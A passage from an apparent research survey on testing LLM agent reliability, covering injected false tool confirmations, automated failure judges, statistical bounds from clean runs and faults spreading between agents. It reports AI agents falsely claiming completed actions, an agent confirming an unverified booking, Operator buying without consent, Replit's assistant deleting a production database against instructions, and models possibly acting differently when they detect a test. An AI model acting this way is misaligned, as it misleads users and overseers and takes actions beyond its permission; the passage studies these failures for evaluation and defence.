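| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 | 25 of 25 |
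| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 | 26 or 27 of 27 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro has the worst possible adoption rate, but it never saw a contradiction, so its runs don't show how it handles one. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged booking in time in every run and relied on the false confirmation only once. At least 13 of the 17 runs in which an agent relied on the confirmation despite the evidence came from DeepSeek Flash, which ran with its thinking mode off. The 30% therefore mostly reflects how DeepSeek Flash behaves in that mode.

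A tester can't control when the evidence appears by choosing the case, either. Three of the models ran each case up to three times, and in 11 of 89 case-model combinations the evidence appeared at different times in different runs, for instance before first use in one run and after it in another. The tester has to work out the timing from each trajectory.

The shop results show the same pattern more weakly. Agents adopted the wrong product option in 15 of 25 runs where the evidence was timely and in 32 of 33 where it came late. Under a stricter rule for which cases qualified, the first figure was 6 of 13, so the exact rate with timely evidence depends on judgements about what the agent should have recognised as relevant.

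### A cue to read the booking again

Whether an agent rereads a record can depend on the interface. He and colleagues repeated the blocked-update test without the cue that had encouraged agents to read the reservation back, using every model except GPT-5.6 Terra. This gave 115 pairs of runs.

| | With the cue | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the booking again | 61 | 18 |
| Agent saw the unchanged booking before first use | 54 | 0 |
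| Agent adopted the fault | 76 | 115 |

A tester who had only the version without the cue would see the models adopt the error in every run and might conclude that they can't resist a false confirmation. With the cue, the same models avoided the error in 39 of 115 runs. They were presumably just as able to weigh evidence in both versions, but without the cue they had nothing to weigh against the confirmation when they accepted it.

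In another check, the researchers kept the false confirmation and changed the booking record to agree with it. DeepSeek Flash and V4 Pro then adopted the fault in all 56 runs, up from 47. This suggests that the contradiction, not chance, had stopped the models from adopting the fault in the other nine runs. It also shows that adoption alone can't count as a fault in the agent, because even a perfect agent would tell the customer that her flight had changed if every available source agreed that it had.

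The researchers warn that neither check proves that the timing of the evidence caused the difference. A cue to read the booking may also make an agent more careful in other ways.

### Correcting the error later

Some testers score only how a run ends. In the blocked-update test, this gives a very different picture from scoring the first error.

In 27 runs, agents saw the unchanged booking only after relying on the confirmation, and in 26 of these they had stopped endorsing the false claim by the end. In another 17 runs, agents saw the unchanged booking first but relied on the confirmation anyway, and in 14 of these they still endorsed the claim at the end. For an agent that looks late, the booking is new information and a reason to drop the claim, but an agent that has already overlooked the booking may get no further prompt to reconsider.

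GPT-5.6 Terra's failure rate depends heavily on the choice of score. It adopted the fault in all 25 runs. It looked late in 20 of those runs, and in at least 19 of them it no longer endorsed the false claim at the end. Its failure rate is therefore 100% when scored by the first error, but at most 24% when scored by its final position.

Late correction is also less reliable for some faults. In the shop, agents that saw the product record too late still endorsed the wrong option at the end of 20 of 32 runs.

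A correction also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as booking her a hotel for the extra nights. He and colleagues therefore treat avoiding an error, correcting a statement and repairing the damage as separate outcomes, though their data cover only the first two.

A correct final answer doesn't show that the agent noticed the injected fault. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* took successful question-answering runs, replaced one important tool reply in each with a false one, and let three models continue with working tools. Of the runs judged, 87.5% ended with the right answer, but 54.8% did so without the agent acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. The agent might, for example, have found the right fact in a later search without comparing it with the false one.

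### Can automated judges find the first error?

Working out the timing by hand is slow, so He and colleagues tested whether existing tools for analysing trajectories could do it. Three people independently reviewed 120 runs with faults, without knowing which model had produced them, and a fourth settled every disagreement. The reviewers agreed closely about adoption (kappa 0.97), and when all three found a first error, they chose the same step in 84 of 86 cases.

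The study's own labelling procedure, which uses detailed rules for each case, matched the human verdict on adoption in 111 of the 120 runs. The more general methods did much worse. Their adoption score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is the share of reported adoptions that were real and $R$ is the share of real adoptions that the method reported.

| Method | $F_1$ for adoption | False alarms in runs without adoption | First error located exactly |
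|---|---|---|---|
| Format check on tool replies | 0 | 0 of 32 | 0% |
| LLM judge | 0.64 | 15 of 22 | 34% |
| LLM judge told what would contradict the fault | 0.82 | 16 of 20 | 49% |
| AgentRx, a diagnosis program, given similar information | 0.82 | 16 of 30 | 51% |
| Judge that only names the faulty step | – | – | 47% |
| Rules learned from normal database records | 0.77 | 29 of 32 | 0% |

The false-alarm totals differ because some methods declined to give a verdict on some runs.

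A score of 0.82 is lower than a program would get by answering "adopted" every time. Because the agent adopted the fault in 88 of the 120 runs, such a program would be right in about 73% of its reports and miss no adoptions, for an $F_1$ of about 0.85. None of the methods in the table beats that, because they raise too many false alarms. The better LLM judge reported adoption in 16 of the 20 runs where it gave a verdict and the agent had not adopted the fault. These methods often detect that something in the run is wrong without establishing that the agent adopted the fault.

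Locating the first error was harder still, and being off by a step or two can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the agent tells the customer the wrong date at step 7 and sees the unchanged booking at step 8. The agent checked too late, but if a judge places the first error at step 9, it appears to have seen the evidence and ignored it. The learned rules came within one step of the true first error in 51% of adopted runs, but never identified the exact step.

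Judges also failed most often when nothing in the trajectory contradicted the false confirmation, so the run looked like an ordinary success. AgentRx recognised 93% of adoptions when counterevidence came before first use and 90% when it came afterwards, but only 9% when it never came. More than half of the adoptions in the blocked-update test had no counterevidence.

Some of the location errors may arise because the judge is asked a different question. The judge that only names a step uses a method from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a study of how to trace the cause of a failed run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target of such work as the earliest step whose error ultimately makes the system fail. In the airline example, a judge could reasonably pick the step where the agent decided not to check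 the booking, one step before it first relied on the false date.

Judges have trouble with false claims of success even without an injected fault. In a single-author workshop paper, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 runs on $\tau^2$-Bench. In 45% of the failed airline runs, the agent claimed in its last message to have done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund.

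Advani tested whether five judge models, given several prompts, could distinguish these runs from real successes. He scored each judge by the chance that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65, even with the task's full specification. Runs with confident phrases got higher marks for completion regardless of what had happened. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. But it was trained on examples from the same benchmark, and the labels came partly from phrases in the last message, so it might do worse elsewhere.

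### Should the agent have looked?

A critic could reply that this is too lenient on the agents. Every case in SSCBench had a way to get the evidence in time, so an agent that never looked at the booking could have looked. On this view, never checking is itself a failure, and 101 bad runs out of 141 is the right number to report.

An agent can do real harm by not checking whether an action succeeded. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was booking flights on a website. The agent didn't take the page snapshot that would have shown whether the booking had gone through. It still announced that the booking had gone through, then added two flights to the user's calendar as confirmed.

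An agent that doesn't check the evidence needs a different repair from one that checks it and draws the wrong conclusion. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) separated these failures in 12,000 question-answering runs with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini. Their agents could search for passages, see short snippets and open the full text. Some answered without opening anything or after reading too little, and others answered wrongly after reading at least one of the relevant passages. Only 11% to 13% of the wrong answers showed both problems.

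Roh and Han then changed the software around the model to reject any answer until the agent had opened a passage. Accuracy rose by 15 to 20 percentage points on questions that the agent would otherwise have answered without reading. Giving the agent the same text without making it open the passage produced less than half of that gain. So a tester who gives an agent the evidence may not learn what the agent would do if it had to look for the evidence itself.

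An agent can also fail both to use the evidence it has and to check for more. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra control robot arms, mostly in simulation. In a later analysis of false claims of success, a fresh copy of a model looked at the last camera images the agent had received before its claim. It recognised the failure in 70% of Claude's cases and 81% of GPT-6 Astra's. Claude had made 70% of its false claims without taking another look, and GPT-6 Astra had made 92% of its false claims that way. In at least 40% of Claude's cases and 73% of GPT-6 Astra's, the failure must therefore have been visible and the agent must not have looked again. Telling these agents to look again might help, but they already had evidence of failure that they hadn't used.

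The critic's standard is also hard to apply to every action. A confirmation from a booking system is usually true, and people rarely reopen a reservation to make sure. Checking every update takes an extra call and some time. Suppose that one confirmation in 1,000 is false, that each false one costs the airline $200 to fix, and that a look-up costs one cent. Skipping the check then costs an average of 20 cents per update, so checking is worth it. It might not be worth it for a change to a customer's seat preference. So whether never checking is a mistake depends on the stakes and on how reliable the tool is, and SSCBench doesn't vary either.

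As Kraishan also found, asking agents to check has a limited effect. Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting tool replies with further calls. Adoption of wrong search results fell only from 75% to 70%, and adoption of wrong calculations from 40% to 30%. In some runs the agent didn't need a further call. When two Qwen models adopted a wrong calculation, the conflict appeared in their reasoning in at least 88% of runs, and the correct value usually did too.

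A developer can run the check in the harness instead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper that runs one after an uncertain result, much like the reconciliation step that Xu tested. As described, the wrapper wouldn't catch the blocked update, because a clear confirmation doesn't trigger the check. To catch it, the developer would have to run the check after every important change, whatever the tool reports.

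## What the test suites leave untested

Suppose the developer adds that check, and the airline assistant then passes 300 tests in a row. Testers can already correct for some of the ways this result can mislead. They can match their mix of faults to bug reports, as Iannillo and colleagues did, use each trajectory to work out when the agent saw the evidence, as He and colleagues did, and read the source code to find workflows that a chat-only tester would miss. Even then, much remains untested, starting with failures too rare to appear in 300 tests.

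### How rare a failure can 300 clean runs rule out?

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent fails on a task. If the runs are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

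The approximation works when $p$ is small, because $\ln(1-p)$ is then close to $-p$, and $-\ln 0.05$ is about 2.996.

After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. An airline that handles 10,000 tasks a day could therefore still have about 100 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the tester would need about 30,000 clean runs. (Bhardwaj's figure for the same 1% bound was 381 runs, partly because that interval is two-sided.)

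Many published tests use far fewer runs. *AgentCheck* (2026) tried twelve types of tool fault on five agent configurations, with ten runs for each combination. One Gemini agent passed all ten runs for six of the fault types. For ten runs, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, so an agent with a perfect score might still fail about one time in four.

If 300 runs consist of 30 attempts at each of ten tasks, and the agent's success depends mainly on the task, the effective sample size is close to ten. The upper bound on the failure rate after 300 clean runs also rises from 1% to 2% if the test oracle catches only half of all failures.

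The bound applies only to the kind of task the runs came from, and fuzzed requests are not a random sample of what customers ask. A fuzzer looks for unusual inputs, and a greybox fuzzer bases new ones on earlier results, so its runs aren't independent either. If 2% of fuzzed requests fail, the rate among customers could be much lower, because few people write such requests. It could also be higher, if the fuzzer misses a common request that the agent mishandles. Fuzzing is a good way to find failures, but estimating how common they are requires replaying a random sample of real requests on a copy of the database.

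Even that isn't enough for the worst failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* leaves safety out of its overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look fine in an average. It cites the industrial standard SIL 4, which requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below $10^{-5}$. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 clean runs. A developer can do better by building the rule into the tool, for instance by making the payment system reject any charge without a recorded "yes". The developer can also have people check a random sample of live runs after launch. If they checked 300 a day and found no failures for 30 days, the bound would be about three failures a day.

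### Faults that occur together

Testing 20 disturbances one at a time takes 20 tests, but they can also be combined into $\binom{20}{2} = 190$ pairs and $\binom{20}{3} = 1{,}140$ triples. At ten runs each, the pairs and triples would take 13,300 runs per task.

Most suites change one thing per run, so the tester knows which change did the harm. Kraishan injected one fault, once, and AgentEval's simulated customer departs from the known route in one way. Gupta's fault profiles give each type of fault its own probability, so one run can contain several faults, but a pass rate for the whole mixture doesn't show which faults are worse together.

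A second fault can do a lot of damage if it removes the agent's way of recovering from the first. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) showed this in systems of several agents that send each other messages. In the sequential layout, a worker agent sends its evidence to a verifier, which passes it to the agent that makes the final decision. The flat layout adds a direct route from the worker to the final agent. The researchers corrupted the evidence on its way and counted successes out of 18 runs. The protected versions of these systems check the evidence and fetch it again if something is wrong.

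| Where the corruption reached | Sequential | Sequential, protected | Flat | Flat, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message only | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| First message and attempts to recover | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tester who corrupted only the first message would conclude that the protection and the second route both work perfectly. Both failed completely when the same fault also reached them. This could easily happen if, for example, one faulty database supplied all the evidence.

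Testers can cover several pairs of disturbances in one run. A run with five disturbances contains ten pairs, and a well-chosen set of 21 runs, with four or five disturbances each, contains all 190 pairs exactly once. If a run fails, the tester can remove disturbances one at a time to find the combination responsible. But some faults hide others. If a look-up times out, the agent never sees the wrong value it would have returned. The table suggests that it would be less work to start by finding out how the agent recovers from each single fault, then disrupting that recovery as well.

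### Faults that spread from one agent to another

In the main experiment, Zhou and colleagues ran 100 tasks, including web browsing, programming and office work, on DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models. In each of 15,882 runs, a message between agents got lost, arrived late or had the wrong content, and 80.2% of these runs failed. That rate overstates the effect of the message faults, because some tasks would have failed anyway. Some runs also had to pass a check on the evidence. In one Reddit task, the final answer matched the expected one, but the run counted as a failure because a message lacked three required pieces of evidence.

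Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, 26.3% when its content was wrong, and zero when a message carrying evidence never arrived. This resembles the difference between reported and silent faults in tools, since an agent can't easily tell that part of a well-formed message is missing.

The same fault could be harmless or make a run fail, depending on when it happened. In tasks about running an online shop, the researchers compared 110 pairs of DeepSeek runs in which the agents had no second route. When a tool's reply went missing while the worker was still browsing, the worker got another reply in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without another reply all failed. When the worker's evidence went missing after browsing ended, all 110 runs failed.

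The flat layout succeeded in 53.0% of runs with faults, compared with about 3% for the two layouts without a second route. Much of this advantage comes from the design of the experiment, because the second route carried a copy of the evidence made before the fault. When the fault came before the copy was made, the flat layout was less than one percentage point better. Still, moving to the flat layout fixed 19% to 27% of failures in a matched comparison, while swapping one model for another fixed at most 4.5%. A suite that tests each model alone would miss the effect of layout. *MAS-FIRE* (2026), which injects 15 types of fault within and between agents, also found that designs with feedback loops neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse.

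AgentChaos, a program by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), instead corrupts the model's own replies before the rest of the system receives them, for instance by cutting them off at 30% of their length. The table shows how many percentage points, on average, four multi-agent systems lost on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

| Model | MapCoder | EvoMAC | AutoGen | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
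| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 18.5 | 19.4 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 23.5 | 21.4 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 19.9 | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 19.1 |

MapCoder passes work in a fixed order from planner to coder to debugger, so an early bad reply affects every later step. MapCoder did worst with every model. According to the project's website, the whole ranking is identical for all four models, but in the site's own figures EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and the second most with the other three.

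AgentChaos also includes eight "compound" faults, the worst of which lowered MapCoder's score by 86 points. This is weak evidence about combinations of faults, because several of the eight involve only one change, such as a slow reply or an old reply sent again. A single early fault also lowered a pipeline system's score by up to 84 points.

Claims that faults spread need a comparison with ordinary variation between runs. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, delayed one step of ChatDev, a team of programming agents, by one second. On average, runs took 48 seconds longer when they delayed a call to the model and 59 seconds longer when they delayed a message between agents. The medians were only 13.9 and 6.6 seconds, so a few long runs must have raised the averages. Seyedghorban and colleagues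 interpret this as a small delay growing as it spreads. But a pause doesn't change anything the agents read, and separate runs of ChatDev may differ by many seconds even without one. Comparing pairs of runs without a delay would show how much of the extra time the delay caused.

The best protection against incomplete messages is to list what each message must contain, reject any that falls short, and fetch the information again from its source. In Zhou and colleagues' test of protective measures, this raised success with incomplete messages from 55.6% to 100%. Resending a corrupted message doesn't help. Fetching again only after a failed check, rather than every time, saved two web requests per fault-free run.

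### Bugs in the software around the model

An agent can also fail because the software around the model has a bug. Many harnesses rely on a framework, which turns the model's text into tool calls, stores its memory and passes on results. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested three popular frameworks, LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, by calling their functions directly.

LogicHunter uses a language model to write valid but extreme inputs, based on the framework's documentation and real programs that use it. The model also adds checks for what the tested function should return, so the test can detect a wrong result that raises no error. A second agent then investigates each suspicious result by reading the documentation and source code and running small experiments. LogicHunter reports a bug only if four independent investigations agree.

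It found 40 bugs that nobody had reported before, and only eight of them raised an error. Developers had confirmed 30 and fixed 26.

| Part of the framework | Bugs | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to models and outside services | 14 | Failed calls, badly converted replies |
| Workflow control | 8 | The agent stops partway |
| Memory and retrieval | 8 | Wrong ranking, polluted context |
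| Settings and data formats | 6 | Fields disappear without an error |
| Reading tool calls and outputs | 4 | Tool calls go missing, arguments change |

A tester could easily blame the model for any of these. Suppose the airline assistant tells a customer that it will cancel her booking and writes a correct call to `cancel_reservation`, but the framework drops the call. The trajectory then shows a promise and no action, which is what Cao and colleagues observed in GPT-5. Nothing suggests that a bug caused their result, but a tester can't rule one out without the model's original output.

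Automated diagnosis can't yet reliably identify what went wrong in a run. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) gave models 275 records of runs, most of which contained one of ten types of fault. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, named the right type 24.8% of the time. In the AgentChaos tests, existing methods recognised cut-off replies, the most harmful fault, only 4.3% of the time. According to the project's website, developers tend to attribute this fault to the model's ability.

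Long and colleagues don't show how often these bugs affect working agents, because they called the functions with deliberately extreme inputs. LogicHunter's investigating agent found only about 72% of the 28 real bugs in a sample of 1,000 failed tests, though roughly nine in ten of its reports were correct.

A developer can test the harness separately by replaying stored model replies through it, as Xu did with retries. Because the replies are the same every time, the harness is at fault if it receives the right tool call and outputs the wrong one. Running the same model in a second harness, as Ye did, is a rougher check that needs no access to the code.

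### When the model recognises a test

A model that detects it is being tested might follow the rules more carefully than usual, or take more risks because nobody's money is at stake. Either way, the result would be a poor guide to how it behaves with customers.

Ye checked whether the models noticed they were being tested by searching their reasoning for words about benchmarks, experiments and artificial settings. DeepSeek V4 Pro never explicitly mentioned a test in 35,095 pieces of reasoning. MiMo-V2.5 did so in 37 of 44,240 (less than 0.1%), but those 37 came from eight of 273 episodes (2.9%). The share of episodes is more useful because a model that has noticed the test may behave differently from then on. MiMo also described tool results as fake or simulated in 0.31% of its reasoning, compared with 0.01% for DeepSeek.

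These rates are low, and leaving out MiMo's eight episodes could change a success rate by at most about three percentage points. But a word search finds only suspicion that a model writes down in the words the researcher thought of, so it can't show that a model had no suspicion. The $3/n$ rule doesn't help either, because pieces of reasoning from the same session aren't independent. The published figures cover only two of the four main models and omit GPT-5.5, the most capable.

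Many tests look artificial. Ye's agent has 15 tools for the same look-up, and the time in $\tau$-bench's airline tests is always 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. The best available remedy is to compare tests with real use. An airline could measure how often its assistant asks for confirmation before a cancellation, both in tests and in a random sample of live conversations about similar bookings. If the rates differ, the test predicts live behaviour poorly, whether or not the model recognised that it was being tested.

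### Repeated trials and real bugs

Fuzzing researchers have dealt with weak evaluations before. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees and colleagues, 2018) argues that repeated trials and the number of real bugs found matter more than proxy scores such as code coverage. A single run can succeed by luck, and a fuzzer can execute a faulty line of code without detecting the fault.

The fuzzers and test generators compared with LogicHunter covered up to 57% of the lines in the code under test but reported no bugs. A better oracle would hardly have helped them. Long and colleagues applied their own oracle to the 506 plausible failures those tools had produced, checked the results by hand, and found one real bug, which LogicHunter had also found. The oracle of FLARE's closest competitor couldn't recognise most failures, a different problem that coverage also didn't reveal.

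Few agent studies meet both parts of the standard. Long and colleagues come closest on real bugs, because the frameworks' developers confirmed most of the bugs they found. Long and colleagues also repeated the test of their oracle five times. Lin and colleagues repeated AgentEval's whole search five times and confirmed faults by hand in 43 runs, but the faults were in benchmark agents that no company uses. Meng and colleagues repeated their memory searches three times and counted distinct failures, though their oracle is strict and may include some failures that no user would notice. AgentAssay is furthest from the standard, because the agents in its main cost experiments had no failures to find.

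Real bugs are hard to count because several can share a root cause, as in LogicHunter, whose 40 bugs have only 32 separate causes. A good study would give each method the same budget, repeat the whole search several times, group failures by cause and ask the developers to confirm them. Planted faults are also useful because the tester knows how many there are, but they show only whether a suite finds the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant.

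### A purchase without permission and a deleted database

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites two failures from 2025 that happened outside any test. OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation, and Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite being told not to.

A workflow-boundary test could well have caught the purchase. In this test, the tester asks the agent to find a price, never agrees to buy, and then checks whether the shop has an order. A test that checked only whether the agent found the right product might have recorded a success. AgentEval exposed the same kind of fault in the airline's agent.

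The deletion would have been harder to catch. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's fullest suite includes requests for forbidden actions. But Replit's assistant already had an instruction forbidding the deletion, so a tester would have needed to know how often it disobeyed instructions and under what conditions. If it disobeyed in one session in 1,000, a test of 300 sessions would have a 74% chance of missing the problem.

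Removing the agent's permission to delete the database would have been much more reliable than any number of such tests. The developer could then check the restriction without running the model, by trying to delete a copy of the database with the agent's credentials and confirming that the system blocks the attempt.
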